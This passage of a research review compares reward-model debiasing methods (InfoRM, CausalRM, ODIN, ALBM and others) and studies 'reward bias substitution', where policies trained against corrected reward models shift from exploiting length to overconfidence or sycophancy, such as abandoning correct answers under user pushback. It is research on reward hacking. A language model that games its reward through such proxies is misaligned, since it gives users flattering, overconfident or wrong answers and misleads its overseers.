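InfoRM moves up to second place when TriviaQA is excluded. With the same policy, it also came second to DIR on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. With the other policy, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, InfoRM came last on MT-Bench and on the nine benchmarks, with or without TriviaQA. Its ranking therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the test.

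InfoRM did better in the comparison by Duan and colleagues, where it was clearly more accurate than the standard model and only somewhat less accurate than their own method, BNRM. They object that a bottleneck relies on an implicit notion of relevance and doesn't explicitly separate meaning from nuisance factors. That criticism fits a spurious cue that predicts the label, but it doesn't explain the collapse in mathematics, where InfoRM seems to have lost the most relevant information.

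ODIN's results also conflict. It raised the policy's length-corrected win rate in Liu, Xiong and colleagues' comparison with RRM but lowered it in Kim, Oh and Lee's comparison with rewritten pairs. The experiments used different language models, data, opponents and policy training methods, so neither result refutes the other, but the conflict shows that one comparison isn't enough to establish how good a baseline is.

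### The advantage of running the test

In each of these comparisons, the experimenters' own method had the best overall results. This can happen even if they treated the other methods fairly, because developers choose tasks that suit their method, know which settings matter, and are more likely to publish comparisons in which their method does best.

In the CausalRM experiments, Yang and colleagues ran the baselines with their developers' recommended settings, without tuning them for the new task. For CausalRM, they varied five coefficients and measured accuracy on the same seven mathematics benchmarks used in the main comparison. Accuracy was highest near the settings they had chosen. If they used these results to choose the settings, the comparison overstates CausalRM's advantage. Even if they only checked the settings afterward, CausalRM was running near its best, while nobody knows how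 far the baselines were from theirs.

Better tuning might not reverse the ranking, since accuracy was fairly stable over a wide range of settings and CausalRM also won in dialogue. But it could plausibly erase CausalRM's lead in mathematics, where its policy beat GoalRM's by only 1.5 points in distribution and 1.1 points out of distribution.

It's also uncertain whether the differences between methods persist in larger models. Yang and colleagues trained CausalRM on language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and its average OOD accuracy in mathematics rose from 79.9% to 85.6% to 87.5%. They didn't train the baselines at the smallest and largest sizes, so these figures show that CausalRM improves with scale but not whether it keeps its advantage over the baselines. A larger standard model might rely less on superficial cues because it can judge correctness better, or it might learn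 those cues more precisely.

### The methods compared

No experiment covers all the methods, so the following table combines evidence from different models and datasets. The training times are especially hard to compare. InfoRM took 49% longer to train than a standard model in the DIR experiments. CausalRM has all of InfoRM's main parts and several more, yet it took only 5% longer than a standard model in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The difference probably comes more from the software and hardware than from the methods.

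| Method | Supervision beyond preference pairs | Additional cost | Evidence of robustness | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | None | 49% more training time | Resists planted phrases; good policies in dialogue, collapse in mathematics | Unusual responses, but not why they are unusual |
| CausalRM | None | 5% more training time | Best in its developers' tests | Two latents without named parts |
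| CARD | A label for the attribute | Training an autoencoder | Less affected by planted cues, but no policy tests | Which latent may vary with the attribute |
| ODIN, MMD penalty, DIR | A measurement of each attribute | 33% more training time for DIR | Reduce named biases, with conflicting results for ODIN | Little beyond the named attribute |
| CARP | Several responses per prompt | Training a decoder | Less length bias, but lower accuracy on safety | How well an answer reflects its prompt |
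| GoalRM | None | A second loss on hidden states | Strong mathematics policies, but learns planted phrases | Estimated quality of unfinished answers |
| RRM | None | More than three times as many pairs | Less length bias, but lower accuracy on reasoning | Nothing new |
| ReCouPLe | Reasons for some preferences | Collecting the reasons | Strong results, but only with simulated robots | How much of the reward fits the stated reason |
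| Projection, SteerRM, BiasReducer | Matched pairs or attribute measurements | No retraining of the reward model | Reduce length and formatting biases; projection fails on user agreement | Directions or features linked to a named bias |
| SARM, BNRM | None | Training an autoencoder for SARM | Good general accuracy, but little evidence on specific biases | Named features, some with misleading names |

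## Does removing one signal cause new errors?

Removing one signal can cause new errors in two ways. Once a policy no longer gains reward from length, it may exploit a correlated feature instead, such as a confident tone. The filter can also remove a valid reason for a preference, since people sometimes want the longer answer. Researchers have reported both problems, mostly when correcting for length, but some of their results are weaker evidence than they seem.

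### What happens to a correlated feature

Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction makes a reward model rely less on one spurious feature but shifts the policy toward another. How this happens depends on whether developers edit the finished model or retrain it.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per unit of length and 0.2 per unit of a second feature. In one version, the second feature is the use of lists, which has a correlation of 0.6 with length. In the other it is confidence, which has a correlation of $-0.6$ with length because hedging takes extra words. If the features are Gaussian with variance 1 in the reference policy's responses and the KL coefficient is 1, optimization changes the average of the second feature by

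$$w_2 + \rho\, w_{\text{length}}$$

where $w_2$ is the feature's own weight and $\rho$ its correlation with length. The table compares two corrections. The first sets the weight on length to zero. The second retrains the model without access to length, so that the remaining feature reproduces the original scores as closely as it can.

| Reward model | Weight on lists | Change in lists | Weight on confidence | Change in confidence |
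|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $-0.1$ |
| Length weight set to zero | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Retrained without length | 0.5 | 0.5 | $-0.1$ | $-0.1$ |

Retraining raises the weight on lists from 0.2 to 0.5 because lists now serve as a proxy for length. The policy uses as many lists as before, and its answers still get longer, but by 0.3 units instead of 0.62.

The simple edit causes a problem with confidence. The policy becomes more confident even though the weight on confidence stays at 0.2. The reward for length had indirectly favored hedging, which partly offset the reward for confidence, and the edit removes that effect.

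A penalty that forces the score to be uncorrelated with length, like ODIN's, has a different side effect. In the version with lists, the closest such score has weights of $-0.12$ on length and $0.2$ on lists. The negative weight on length offsets the reward for lists, but it also makes long answers without lists score too low.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per hundred tokens, and ran each setting four times.

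| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the strongest penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions fell by 15 points and the policy's stated confidence rose by 4, but multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't change. Training without a penalty produced neither the drop nor the rise, so the penalty probably caused both.

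Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because reward models often penalize hedging, and hedging makes responses longer. However, they acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on stated confidence. The policy also became overconfident mainly by giving more wrong answers, and a preference for confident wording doesn't fully explain that. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%.

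The experiment is also a poor test of carefully removing a bias. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so the policy was hardly exploiting length. The strongest penalty made answers considerably shorter than before training. The result therefore shows the effects of applying a heavy penalty to the score, and a filter that made the reward model neutral about length might not have the same effects.

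The evidence for a shift toward sycophancy is weaker. The penalty didn't significantly change how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. But Lamparth and colleagues found a correlation that could cause such a shift. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to descriptions of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A preference for short answers could therefore favor endorsement. The models' separate yes-or-no verdicts had no reliable association with length.

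### Corrections that overshoot within a prompt

A correction can also create the opposite bias in the feature it targets. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) introduced the length correction that we compared with projection earlier. The method subtracts a single curve relating score to length, and the paper reports consistent improvements in length-corrected win rates.

The correction works much less well within prompts than across them. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the within-prompt correlation between score and length in the smallest Skywork model went from 0.088 to $-0.228$, so a slight preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. In best-of-N selection, two of the five corrected models chose worse answers than the originals, winning 48.7% and 48.2% of comparisons after adjusting for length.

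If a reward model gives higher scores to all answers on topics that call for long ones, the pooled curve includes this difference between topics in its estimate of the effect of length. Subtracting the curve then penalizes the longer answers to each prompt too much. A more flexible curve, such as the one that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits with a small model, has the same problem if it depends only on length.

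### Why a benchmark can't certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows every response's true quality. In their construction, the reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the benchmark. The four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their responses. The table shows how the correction changes the optimized policy when the KL coefficient is 1.

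| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.5$ | 0 | $+0.5$ | Success |
| 0.5 | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ | $+0.5$ | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $-0.5$ | $-0.1$ | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5$ | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so their benchmark scores are identical. The result depends on the starting policy, which the benchmark doesn't include.

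The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it includes any change in another spurious feature. In the third row, for example, confidence falls. The proof still holds, since if the correlation with confidence were negative, confidence would rise.

A second theorem shows that testers can distinguish these outcomes by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction. This is true almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in the policy. The test also requires a measure of true quality and a list of the spurious features that matter. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on mitigation and found that none reported enough about other features to rule out substitution.

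### Which filters the argument covers

The formal argument covers corrections that reduce a reward model's reliance on one named feature, including length penalties, ODIN and null-space projection. However, the proof that a correction leaves the other weights unchanged applies only to subtracting the feature's estimated contribution from the score. Lamparth and colleagues extend the comparison of policies to methods that change the training loss or data, because the comparison doesn't depend on how developers produced the second policy.

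Information bottlenecks and CausalRM's factorization don't target a named feature, so the theorems about removing one don't directly apply. But if a bottleneck discards a faint sign of correctness, training may still put more weight on a remaining feature that correlates with it, as the retrained model in the example did with lists. Compression can also weaken useful features directly, as it did with safety features in Liu and Shukla's experiments. Nobody appears to have tested whether either kind of filter causes such substitution.

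### When the longer answer is better

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that length corrections remove a legitimate reason to prefer one answer over another. For example, a request to explain something simply may call for a detailed answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a short one.

They trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared their method, ALBM, with two baselines. One balances the data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often, and the other is ODIN. ALBM was also a baseline in the DIR experiments.

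| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures on "length-sensitive" pairs | Failures on "length-neutral" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failures on pairs labeled length-sensitive. Bu and colleagues based the labels on the responses rather than the prompt, calling a pair length-neutral if the preferred response was the shorter one and length-sensitive otherwise. A model that always chose the longer response would have almost no failures on the length-sensitive pairs and would fail on all the length-neutral ones. Any correction that reduces a preference for length is therefore likely to increase failures on length-sensitive pairs, even if length was never a good reason to prefer a response.

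The loss of overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections removed something useful for predicting annotators' choices. It doesn't show that the annotators had good reasons for those choices, because a model also loses accuracy when it stops reproducing their biases.

Another test used four Reddit communities, including ones about baking and legal advice. The correlation between human ratings and length varied by community, and ALBM's sensitivity to length matched this variation more closely than ODIN's did. This supports the claim that the role of length depends on the topic, though four communities are a small sample.

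### Letting the value of length depend on the prompt

ALBM has a quality head and a length head, like ODIN, but it keeps both. A third head reads the prompt $x$ and outputs a weight $g(x)$ for the length score:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 1, while a long one has scores of 0.8 and 2. The long answer scores higher if $g(x) = 0.5$, at 1.8 to 1.5, but the short answer scores higher if $g(x) = 0$, at 1.0 to 0.8.

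GPT-4o compared policies trained against these reward models with one trained against the standard model. ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. The policy trained with length balancing won 25% and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 206 for ODIN and 228 for ALBM. If GPT-4o favors longer answers, that could explain part of this ranking. But the standard policy wrote the longest answers, at 261 tokens, and lost to ALBM's policy more often than it won.

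ALBM wasn't always more accurate than a standard reward model. It did worse on technical questions from Stack Exchange (59.1% versus 60.7%) and when built on Llama-3-8B (63.3% versus 64.5%). In both cases it was still more accurate than balancing and ODIN, so it seems to reduce the accuracy lost by correcting for length without eliminating that loss.

ALBM also can't distinguish justified preferences for length from unjustified ones, because it learns $g(x)$ from the same annotator choices as everything else. If annotators reading legal advice are impressed by long answers they don't understand, $g(x)$ will be high for legal questions.

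### Why preference data can't settle what is spurious

Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer 80% of the time when a prompt asks for an explanation and 20% of the time when it asks for a fact. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, annotators prefer the longer answer half the time overall. Length alone carries no information about the label, but it carries 0.19 nats once we know the kind of prompt. A filter based on the overall correlation would not correct for length, although length predicts the label for both kinds of prompt.

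Separating the prompts reveals the pattern but doesn't explain it. Annotators may prefer long explanations because they learn more from them, or because long text looks authoritative. Either reason could lead to exactly the same choices, so telling them apart requires evidence beyond the preference data, such as a test of what readers learned or a judgment about what the reward model should value.

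Whether removing a signal causes new errors also depends on whose preferences count. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which a rule favoring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in one dataset and 40.8% in another. They also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same mental health responses using the same criteria. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Based on interviews, the study attributed consistent differences between them to incompatible clinical frameworks. One psychiatrist may therefore consider a feature irrelevant when another considers it a good reason for a rating.

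Lamparth and colleagues' definition gives each feature a single label for all prompts. A feature that matters on some prompts counts as relevant, so an increase in it wouldn't count as substitution under their test, even where the increase is harmful. User agreement, which was hard to remove by projection, poses the same problem because it is helpful only when the user is right.

### Possible remedies

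One remedy is to make the invariance requirement depend on the prompt. In the earlier notation, where $T(z)$ is the text as it would have been with attribute value $z$, the requirement becomes

$$r(T(z)) - r(T(z')) = d(x, z, z')$$

Here $d$ is the difference that changing the attribute should make for prompt $x$. Ordinary invariance sets $d$ to zero for every prompt. Choosing $d$ is difficult because learning it from preferences, as ALBM in effect does, can reproduce the annotators' biases.

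Another option is to define the unwanted attribute more narrowly. Kim and colleagues use rewritten pairs with the aim of removing the reward for padding while still rewarding a long explanation for its content. This addresses much of Bu and colleagues' objection, but not when the prompt specifies a length, such as a 500-word essay.

**Correcting several attributes at once** leaves fewer features that optimization pressure can shift to. In the earlier example, removing the weights on both length and confidence would stop the policy from drifting toward either. In BiasReducer's policy tests, combined edits reduced both length and sycophancy, which is encouraging. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that such tests can rule out substitution only among the features they measure. Correcting correlated attributes together may also remove more of the useful information they share.

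BiasReducer chooses the size of its edit using held-out preferences, which guards against a large loss of accuracy. This method can't identify the right size if the held-out annotators share the bias, because a model that keeps the bias will predict their choices better. Lamparth and colleagues instead recommend trying several partial corrections and measuring the true quality of the resulting policies. If a partial correction improves quality and the full one reduces it, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction makes the policy worse, the attribute probably carried useful information.

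They also recommend testing with at least two starting policies from different model families and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Developers can run these tests with best-of-N selection, which doesn't require training a policy for each correction, but they still need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's biases.
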